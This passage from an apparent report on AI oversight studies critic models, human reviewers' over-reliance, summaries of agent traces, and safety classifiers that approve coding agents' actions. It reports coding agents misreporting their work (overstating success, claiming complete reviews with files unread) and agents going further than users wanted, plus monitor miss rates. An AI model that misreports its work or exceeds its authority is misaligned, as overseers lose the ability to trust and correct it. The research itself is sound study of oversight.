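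CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. According to McAleese and colleagues, the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and sometimes because they didn't know the software library that the code used. But CriticGPT reported many more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints.

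In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, change, delete or add to them. They often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often added new ones. The resulting reviews were more complete than those contractors wrote alone. They contained fewer invented or trivial bugs than CriticGPT's reviews but were no more complete.

It is unclear why the contractors added so little. They may have found nothing else, or the ready-made list may have discouraged them from looking. The experiment did not measure whether contractors with the list missed bugs they would have caught without it, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

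OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When people rechecked the answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, they found a serious one in 24% of cases. When a second rater checked flawless answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating. The two groups of answers differ because CriticGPT selected the first. Still, the figures suggest that a critic can direct limited human time to the answers most worth rechecking, even if about three-quarters of its reports lead to no serious problem.

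### What higher recall costs

A critic that makes more comments will find more errors and also raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques of each piece of code and choosing the one with the highest total of predicted rating and a bonus for each passage it commented on. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that reported more real bugs and more invented ones. They didn't know which balance would be best for training, and OpenAI had to settle a similar question for the code reviewer it later deployed.

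More recent models face the same trade-off. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had an AI auditor read programs written by another company's model. All of them passed the visible tests, but 110 failed a hidden set and 150 passed it. With one reading per program, the auditor caught 10.7% of the faulty programs. With eight independent readings, any of which could flag a program, it caught 30.0% but also flagged 16.0% of the sound ones.

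In a second experiment, on scientific code, the auditor saw no tests. At first, its instructions opened with the whole research problem, and it objected to some correct code because that code, written for one step, did not solve the whole problem. New instructions made clear that the program had to complete only that step. The table shows both experiments, and its last column assumes, for illustration, that one program in ten is faulty.

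| Code and method | Faulty programs flagged | Sound programs flagged | Precision if 1 in 10 is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General code, 8 readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 17% |
| General code, 20 readings by three groups of models | 48.2% | 36.0% | 13% |
| Scientific code, whole problem, 8 readings | 87.7% | 68.7% | 12% |
| Scientific code, one step, 8 readings | 72.8% | 36.0% | 18% |
| Scientific code, one step, 1 reading | 61.7% | 19.8% | 26% |

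If one program in ten were faulty, an engineer using the auditor with the highest recall would have to look at about 700 of every 1,000 programs, so the auditor would save hardly any reading. With an auditor that had clearer instructions and read each program once, the engineer would look at 240 and find 62 of the 100 faulty programs, provided they recognised every real fault the auditor pointed out.

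Some faults were hard to catch however carefully the code was read. On the general code, the first three groups of models never flagged 57 of the faulty programs. Two AI raters judged that the written specifications for 44 of these did not settle what the program should have done. Dong also found that some apparent false alarms in related tests on data and reported results pointed to real mistakes in the test material. Poor specifications and imperfect answer keys can make an auditor look worse than it is.

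Combining different kinds of checks may be a better way to raise recall. In the test on reported results, a conventional program checked whether each number in a scientific report matched its source. It flagged all 49 inconsistent reports and none of the sound ones. However, it missed all 25 reports in which the same false result appeared everywhere, while the AI auditor flagged 23 of those.

Even correct reports of mistakes can waste an overseer's time. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and researchers confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). They considered only 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, so a reader would go through almost four reports for each substantive mistake. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 inserted mistakes. Current models find more, according to *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026),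 in which the best single model found 71.6% of the errors inserted into papers and several models together found 83.3%.

*More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) argues that as AI reviewers raise more objections, deciding which objections are justified becomes the difficult part. It cites a study in which AI reviewers of scientific papers found problems that people had missed, but repeated one another and were too critical of minor points. The paper recommends that a review also drop objections that the evidence refutes, that the authors have already answered, or that duplicate another objection. Otherwise, a critic that supplies knowledge an overseer lacks also gives the overseer more to review.

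### Where reviewers look

A list of possible errors also affects which parts of the work people examine. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an earlier controlled study in which experienced developers had an AI-written review while they reviewed code. They looked in different places and found additional minor problems, but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

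*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviews of AI-generated video advertisements with and without an AI system's findings. Five employees reviewed the advertisements scene by scene, checking, for example, whether a suitcase had the right wheels or a label was readable. With the findings on screen, a majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of the scenes in 60 advertisements. Two people who reviewed the same advertisements without the findings marked it as wrong in 26% of scenes on average. One of the two had also reviewed them with the findings two weeks earlier, and marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without.

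The AI's flags may have helped reviewers notice faults that are easy to overlook, or persuaded them to report faults that weren't there. Nobody had independently checked which of these scenes were faulty, so Agarwaal and colleagues can't tell how much of the difference was over-trust. Reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's flags about products. On another set of scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the AI's output, only 46% of its product flags were right. This gap doesn't prove that reviewers accepted too many, because the first set probably contained more faults, which would make more of the flags correct. Reviewers also didn't accept every flag, and rejected 153 of the 187 about pronunciation.

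The findings seem to have helped with attention. Without them, the reviewer who worked both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20, while the median time per advertisement fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings, the same reviewer showed no such decline. But slower work alone did not close the gap. Unaided reviews that took at least 4.1 minutes (the median with findings) marked 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the majority with findings on the same advertisements.

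People also tended to miss the problems that the AI missed. In scenes that more than one reviewer saw, 26 of the 29 product problems that the AI had not flagged were noticed by only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 that it had flagged. The list may have drawn attention away from the unflagged problems, or those problems may be harder to see. Either way, a second reviewer with the same list is a weak safeguard against what the list omits.

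People may also stop looking at the original work. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) asked four people to supervise an AI-written critique of a scientific paper. All four found this easier than an ordinary review, but only two chose to consult the paper. A trial with four people and one paper shows little about how common this is.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

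Requiring reviewers to decide before seeing the AI's opinion makes them look at the work itself. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested measures like this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which Jain and colleagues cite as evidence that requiring an initial decision can reduce over-reliance on the AI.

The main drawback is time, because the overseer has to judge every item before the assistant can save any work. For the advertisements, a review took a median of 2.9 minutes without the AI's findings and 4.1 minutes with them, so doing one after the other could take up to about seven minutes. People may also stick with a wrong first answer when the assistant is right, which would replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

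*EduPanel* (2026) had experts rate teaching videos first alone and then with an AI system's ratings. Their accuracy improved, but no group rated the videos a second time without the AI, so the improvement may have come from practice or from taking a second look.

Answering first also offers little protection to people who have no good basis for their answer. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each of a question's two possible answers was to be right. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and gave a new estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate.

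Without further help, participants ended up right 74% of the time. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 without doing any research would have made them right 75% of the time. When GPT-4 was wrong, they became more confident in its answer after seeing it, and more confident still after doing research meant to test it. Their confidence rose less than when GPT-4 was right, so the research had some value. But several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was correct. Someone who doesn't know the field may not recognise a contradiction, or may not find it in 20 minutes.

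Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Their accuracy was 73%, no better than that of participants without the questions. For the twelve answers that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Among the questions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the share was still only 55%. GPT-4 seems to have had trouble directing people to its mistakes, as one would expect if it couldn't detect them.

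Everyone in the experiment saw GPT-4's answer before doing the research, so the results can't show whether people would have done better by researching first and seeing the answer last. For people who know too little to make a good first estimate, researching first seems more promising than making a quick guess, but they would have to research every item in full.

### When people and AI do better together

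A person and an AI system often do worse together than the better of the two would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found this in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a review of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. According to Recchia and colleagues, combinations did worse on decisions and better on creating content. Adding people usually lowered the AI's accuracy when the AI was better than they were, but the combination usually beat both when people were better. The review found no overall effect in either direction for experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone.

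AI help can make people more accurate even when, as in these results, a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone. For example, a person might be right 70% of the time alone and 80% with help from an AI system that is right 90% of the time. The comparison with the AI alone matters when an organisation is deciding whether to let the AI work unchecked.

In the trial by Bowman and colleagues, people with a chat assistant were more accurate than people or the model alone, but this doesn't prove that people can find the AI's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts of the exam questions and found that people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the assistant than those who answered incorrectly. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That strategy would raise accuracy without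 anyone catching an error in an unfamiliar field, and it would help less as models improved. The difference in messages isn't conclusive evidence, though, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. It didn't appear in the transcripts of the story questions, perhaps because nobody knew those answers in advance.

The review helps explain why routing worked in the fact-checking experiments. On the full set of sentences, the checker was better than people, and even people with help did no better than it. Routing gave people only the sentences on which they were already better than the checker, which is when combining people and AI tends to succeed. Jain and colleagues needed reliable right answers from trained fact-checkers to find those sentences, and they expect such answers to become harder to collect as AI systems improve. Without them, an organisation can't tell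 which items its reviewers still judge better than the AI.

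## Experiments with summaries and records of an agent's work

An agent's trace is often too long to read carefully, so overseers tend to work from something shorter, such as a summary or the report that the agent writes when it finishes. A shorter account can omit a detail that would have revealed an error, state a result more broadly than the evidence allows, or repeat something false that the agent wrote about its own work. A reader can catch an overly broad claim by comparing the account with the trace, but this may not expose the agent's false statement, because the trace may contain it too.

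### What readers of a full trace missed

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies at Microsoft Research with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser for a person. Its screen shows the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with AI agents.

In the first study, participants had the agent do three tasks at the same time: put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or break down, the result was wrong for 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

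The wrong pizza order came from a participant who had added garlic puffs and fries. According to the agent's log, the cart now held three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. In the aquarium task, the agent failed to find the youth price for six participants and estimated it. Three of them noticed, but none of the three arrived at the right answer. Most of the wrong recipe lists occurred because the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetiser section. To catch this error, a reader of the trace would have had to notice that a step was missing.

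Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, and some looked mainly at the final result. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

### Three ways to shorten a trace

For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand, each linked to screenshots. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text with citations explained the answer. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Participants then judged whether finished answers were correct. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

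| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows the same sensible steps whether or not the agent carried them out properly. The specification drew attention to what the agent had failed to find. But some participants found it hard to connect to what the agent had done, and they opened the full trace more often with it than with the other two summaries.

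The ranking is tentative. Each kind of summary had its own three tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. People also spent about two minutes longer on each answer when they had the specification, and the extra time may explain some of the errors they found.

### Faster and more confident

The third study tested an interface that combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. In one of the wrong ones, the agent calculated that a group would save $195 with annual passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art, when the right figure was $265.

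Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a slight correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, participants who missed an error rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 7 on average with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the new interface. Dividing the 1.18-point difference by the spread of about 1.34 gives 0.88, which the correction lowers to 0.85.

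When participants recognised a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace (g = −0.65). Over all answers, they were only about 12 seconds faster (g = −0.29). Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% (g = 0.18), a gain of two judgements out of 48. The published figures imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers. The new interface also made them surer of the wrong answers they accepted.

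The design may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers marked up the interface by hand from the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick. Participants often checked parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. They could also redo a task themselves in the browser, which may have made the difference between the two interfaces look smaller than it would be in daily use.

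A sample of 12 can reliably reveal only very large effects. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface might have made people moderately worse or much better. The interval for time on recognised errors runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the interface may not have saved any time. The interval for confidence in missed errors, 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero. Its calculation also treats the 22 misses as independent, although at least one of the 12 people must have made more than one. Studies of this size are more useful for learning how people miss errors than for measuring how often they do.

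### Checks that could not reveal the defect

An overseer can also run tests instead of relying on any account of the work. The 36 programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues observed had to run a set of supplied tests before handing over each piece of code, and they knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They did some further checking in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, but they fixed the defect in only 28.

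One task was to write a function that calculates a club member's balance. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero. The table shows what happened in the 43 tasks where the defect remained.

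| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that was not the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 tasks, participants never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Some asked the agent to check its own code or to write the tests, which left them unsure what remained untested.

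Participants' confidence hardly varied with success. In the first round, it averaged 4.30 out of 5 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed another rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. A manager deciding which approvals to recheck may therefore learn more by asking reviewers whether they checked as carefully as usual than by asking how sure they are.

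Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects before seeing their first-round results and 51% afterwards. They didn't check more often, but they targeted their checks better and were better at interpreting what those checks showed. An obvious failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct piece of code came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

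The tasks were short, and several participants treated them as unimportant. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the balance calculation, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

### Conclusions broader than the evidence

A summary of an agent's work can say that the code works when the evidence shows only that it passed the supplied tests. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this fault in 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles written by ten models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it applied a finding to a whole category of people or things, stated it in the present tense, or turned it into a recommendation.

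In one trial, young people with type 2 diabetes who took a weekly dose of dulaglutide had better blood sugar control over 26 weeks than those who took a placebo. A model's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. The summary left out the dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim about safety.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the same abstracts contained one, first after a plain request for a summary and then after an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

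| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse, so it does not guarantee accurate summaries. Summaries of 100 full medical articles that experts had written for doctors were not clearly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in AI summaries of the same articles as in the expert summaries.

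Peters and Chin-Yee counted some very mild changes, such as "was associated" becoming "is associated", which would mislead few readers. They also finished testing in March 2025, so these rates don't describe current models. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated scientific conclusions higher than either laypeople or experts did, which may explain the tendency. A model that treats a finding as more certain than an expert would may be more likely to omit its limits.

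### What agents report about their own work

Coding agents also make unsupported claims when they describe their own results. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the traces behind them. They found at least one claim that was false or that the trace did not support in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57.

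Of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69% overstated the agent's success. Users had noticed all 339, so the wrong or unsupported claims that nobody challenges may be of other kinds.

The false claims often came with real work. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, submitted the result and reported "Done". But it had sent the changes to the wrong repository, so the proposal the user was waiting for had not changed. In another, an agent ran a program that looks for faults in code but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked", which showed only that the program had run. Because the rest of the output was missing from its record, the agent wrongly reported that everything was clean. A later check found a formatting error.

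A false report also uses up some of the time the agent saved. Dealing with a challenged claim took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded work by the agent. One case in ten took more than 32 minutes.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured omissions and false claims separately. The researchers asked agents based on twelve models to review collections of files with planted defects, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to state how they had scoped the review. A file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line that appeared only in that file. Even so, the agents left files unread in 774 of 1,140 reviews (68%).

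| Review and report | Reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Files unread, report claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |
| Files unread, report did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Files unread, report admitted it | 152 | 77% |

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew the review was incomplete. A score based only on defects found would rank these reports last, even though they misled readers the least. Reports that claimed a complete review were more dangerous because they left out most of the planted defects and gave readers no reason to look further.

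When the researchers required agents to share the work with helper agents, more reviews covered every file. But when a review was still incomplete, the report omitted this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. More capable models were no more likely to report gaps. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, much as training on approval can favour hidden errors, but they did not test this. They chose demanding collections because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the 68% figure does not measure how often it occurs in ordinary work.

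An agent's admission of failure seems more reliable than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built and improved other agents. Nine of their final reports conflicted with the trace or other records, and in all nine the agent claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. One agent reported that its final program worked on both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. An overseer with little time could reasonably check claims of success first.

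Studies of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) have found more favourable results. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions matched their code slightly more closely than people's did, averaging 0.94 against 0.93 on one measure of similarity in meaning. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described the individual steps of a change better than people did, but people summarised the whole change better.

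Similarity scores can't show whether a description is honest, though. A description of the refund change could name the right files and functions and score well, yet omit the old routine that pays customers twice. The quality of the description may also influence the reviewer's decision, since *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) cites earlier research that linked it to how often reviewers accept a change.

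### Summaries linked to their sources

Links to the source make a summary quicker to check. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested such links on GPT-4's summaries of doctors' notes. When a reader pointed at a phrase in the summary, the interface highlighted the matching passage in the note. Twenty people each answered some questions with the links and some without, always with the full note beside the summary.

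When the summary contained an error, people answered 5 of 40 questions correctly without links and 28 of 40 with them. When experts had verified the summary, people answered 30 of 40 correctly without links and 36 of 40 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The links also made people faster. The questions were deliberately tricky and required readers to resolve a conflict between the summary and the note, so the gain would probably be smaller in everyday reading.

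Microsoft's third study also linked a summary to its source, but people caught no more errors. One likely reason is that the experiment with doctors' notes treated the note as the truth, while an agent's trace can contain the agent's own mistakes. A link can help people see that a summary disagrees with its source, but not that the source is wrong. If the log wrongly records three items in the cart, a link from the summary to the log appears to confirm the error, while a link to a screenshot of the cart would expose it.

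Length matters too. A typical note had about 300 words and its summary 150, so both fitted on one screen. Readers could also highlight every passage the summary covered, which showed them what it had left out. In a trace of several hundred steps, most of the text would stay unmarked, and the reader would have to work out which omissions were important.

The links can be wrong. Experts checked 159 of them and found that 129 were fully correct, 18 slightly changed the meaning and 12 were incorrect. The experts took 10 to 25 minutes to check one summary and its links, longer than most people would need to read the note.

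*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) adapts the idea to agents with a system that connects each claim in an agent's report to the commands, files and tests behind it. An AI system draws the connections, but reviewers can still open the original records, such as test output, instead of trusting the agent's description of them. The paper gives two worked examples, which don't show whether reviewers would catch more errors with the system.

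### What people would have read instead

The main argument for summaries is that full traces mostly go unread. According to Yang and colleagues, developers rarely follow each of an agent's actions, and its report is often the only account they read before accepting the work. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues looked at little of what the agent was doing unless something went wrong. Under the break-even model, a summary therefore needs to preserve very little of the trace to improve oversight, as long as it doesn't lead the overseer to check the result itself less carefully.

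The Microsoft studies did not compare summaries with what people would otherwise read, which is often only the agent's closing report. Participants in the third study knew their job was to judge the answers, and they spent almost four minutes on each answer even with the ordinary trace. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life. A summary that gives no advantage over four minutes of careful reading might still help someone who would otherwise spend ten seconds reading the final answer.

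An AI system can also read the whole trace on the overseer's behalf and mark doubtful claims in the report. Yang and colleagues built such a system, FaithDetector, and gave it a list of the kinds of faults they had found. They tested it on 2,356 claims, of which their results imply that about 480 were false or unsupported. FaithDetector flagged about 420 of these and raised about 40 false alarms. Given only a one-sentence request to find such claims, the same model flagged about 290 of them and raised almost 80 false alarms. The list improved both recall and precision, and an overseer would have few flags to check.

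A detector like this checks only what a report claims, so it would miss omissions. In the 213 file reviews where the agent left files unread without mentioning it, the report may contain no false sentence to flag. But an ordinary program can compare the list of files in the task with the files the agent opened, and put the unread ones at the top of the summary.

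## What companies report from code review and agent approvals

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding agents and have published figures on how people oversee them. They have made a series of fixes to their products, and each new fix addresses a problem that an earlier one left unsolved or caused.

### Asking a person about every action

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run commands on a developer's computer, where a bad command can delete files or leak private data. Claude Code originally guarded against this by showing the developer each command or file change and waiting for approval. This applies decomposition to an agent's work, because the developer judges one action at a time instead of a whole three-hour session. Most of these decisions take a few seconds.

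Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says developers had to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and used the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, the approval rate was 97%.

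A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, an attentive developer approves 97 of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. But it points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task, so people don't approve everything. The comparison is only suggestive, because a developer may reject a sound plan in favour of another approach, but rarely has a preference about a command that runs the tests.

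Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command, and that another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. A safeguard that interrupts people too often can therefore lead them to turn it off.

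Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew the firm was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

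The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start, which would explain part of the drop. Tiredness from the session can't be the main cause of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts at work, or not known enough to recognise the danger.

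### Letting a model approve

Both companies then gave the decision to a model. In Anthropic's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check. A separate model, called the classifier, decides whether to allow most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the manual prompts return.

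The classifier has a quick first stage that errs on the side of blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also lets some dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

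The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not argue for a bad action, and it also removed the output of the agent's tools. When the designers put both back, the classifier did worse on the test of agents that had gone too far. But without them, the classifier can't always tell whether the agent looked up a detail, such as the number of a job it wants to cancel, or made it up.

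OpenAI released a similar system for Codex, called auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit the project's files and run commands but cannot use the network. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a second AI agent approves or denies the request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the second agent, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, the user would have had to review 720 requests instead of three.

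The table shows how many dangerous actions each check stopped in the companies' own tests. The two middle rows come from Anthropic's earlier post and describe an older version of auto mode.

| Check | Test | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 1,053 planted commands | 13.6% |
| Anthropic's auto mode | The same commands | 89% |
| Anthropic's auto mode | 52 real cases of an agent going too far | 83% |
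| Anthropic's auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 94.3% |
| OpenAI's auto-review | Artificial cases of an agent going too far | 90.3% |
| OpenAI's auto-review | Artificial cases of hidden instructions hijacking an agent | 99.3% |

On the planted commands, the classifier blocked 800 that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from an inattentive tester as well as the classifier would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed and 15% of those it blocked, so people and the classifier tended to overlook the same ones.

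### What users now depend on

Auto mode relieves people of nearly all the small decisions, but it relies on a classifier to infer what they want. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to, which the user would have known was wrong. Auto mode therefore reduces fatigue but loses some of the knowledge that people brought to these decisions.

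Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what the person did before. A check that misses 17% of dangerous actions is a large improvement for someone who had switched off every prompt, but Anthropic's engineers called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who had read every command carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when an agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

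But by then the person may no longer be following the agent's work. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described scrolling through YouTube while Codex worked in the background. When the agent occasionally asks such a user a question, they lack the context that the earlier prompts would have given them. Long reliance on an assistant may also weaken a person's ability to check its work.

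OpenAI warns that auto-review does not guarantee security, because its testers found cases where the reviewing agent approved commands it should have denied. The system is also not meant to protect against scheming, and it does not review anything the agent does inside the sandbox.

Neither system checks whether the work is correct. The refund change only edits the project's own files, so every edit would go through without a question. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 92, no action affected a shared or outside system, so a check for dangerous actions would have had little to stop. The tasks were mostly research questions and programming in closed test environments, where such actions are rare.

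On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. By November 12, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### How far to trust the companies' figures

Both companies gain when their agents stop less often, because customers find the product more pleasant and the agents get more work done. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. They chose the mode themselves, so they may have been more productive to begin with.

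The same problem affects Anthropic's comparison of real sessions. Its safety system had flagged some sessions for review, and a model graded how much harm each contained. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But the two groups of users may have been doing different work, and the percentages leave out sessions that the system did not flag. Suppose it flags 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 in every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then turn up in 0.63 per 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 per 1,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate.

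OpenAI reports that auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. If those users were approving requests without checking them, auto-review's agreement with them shows that it rarely interrupts anyone, but not that its approvals are right. Trębacz and colleagues list the figure as a measure of usability and report safety separately.

Anthropic asked whether auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That is a fair question for a company deciding whether to replace those prompts, but it sets a low bar. A person who saw only the few actions the classifier flagged as doubtful might do much better than one who sees hundreds, and the published comparison doesn't include such a reviewer.

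There are also reasons to take the figures seriously. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for flaws in the study to explain fully. Anthropic published its 17% miss rate, which it called "the honest number", and hired outside firms to look for weaknesses. One of them, Apollo Research, built a set of artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught.

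The independent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues also supports the general claim that people approve too readily, since its participants were often confident while missing errors. But it concerned defects in finished code, so it doesn't support any particular rate. To measure the effect on safety, a company could randomly assign new users to manual approval or auto mode and count the serious incidents per thousand sessions in each group.

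### An AI reviewer for finished code

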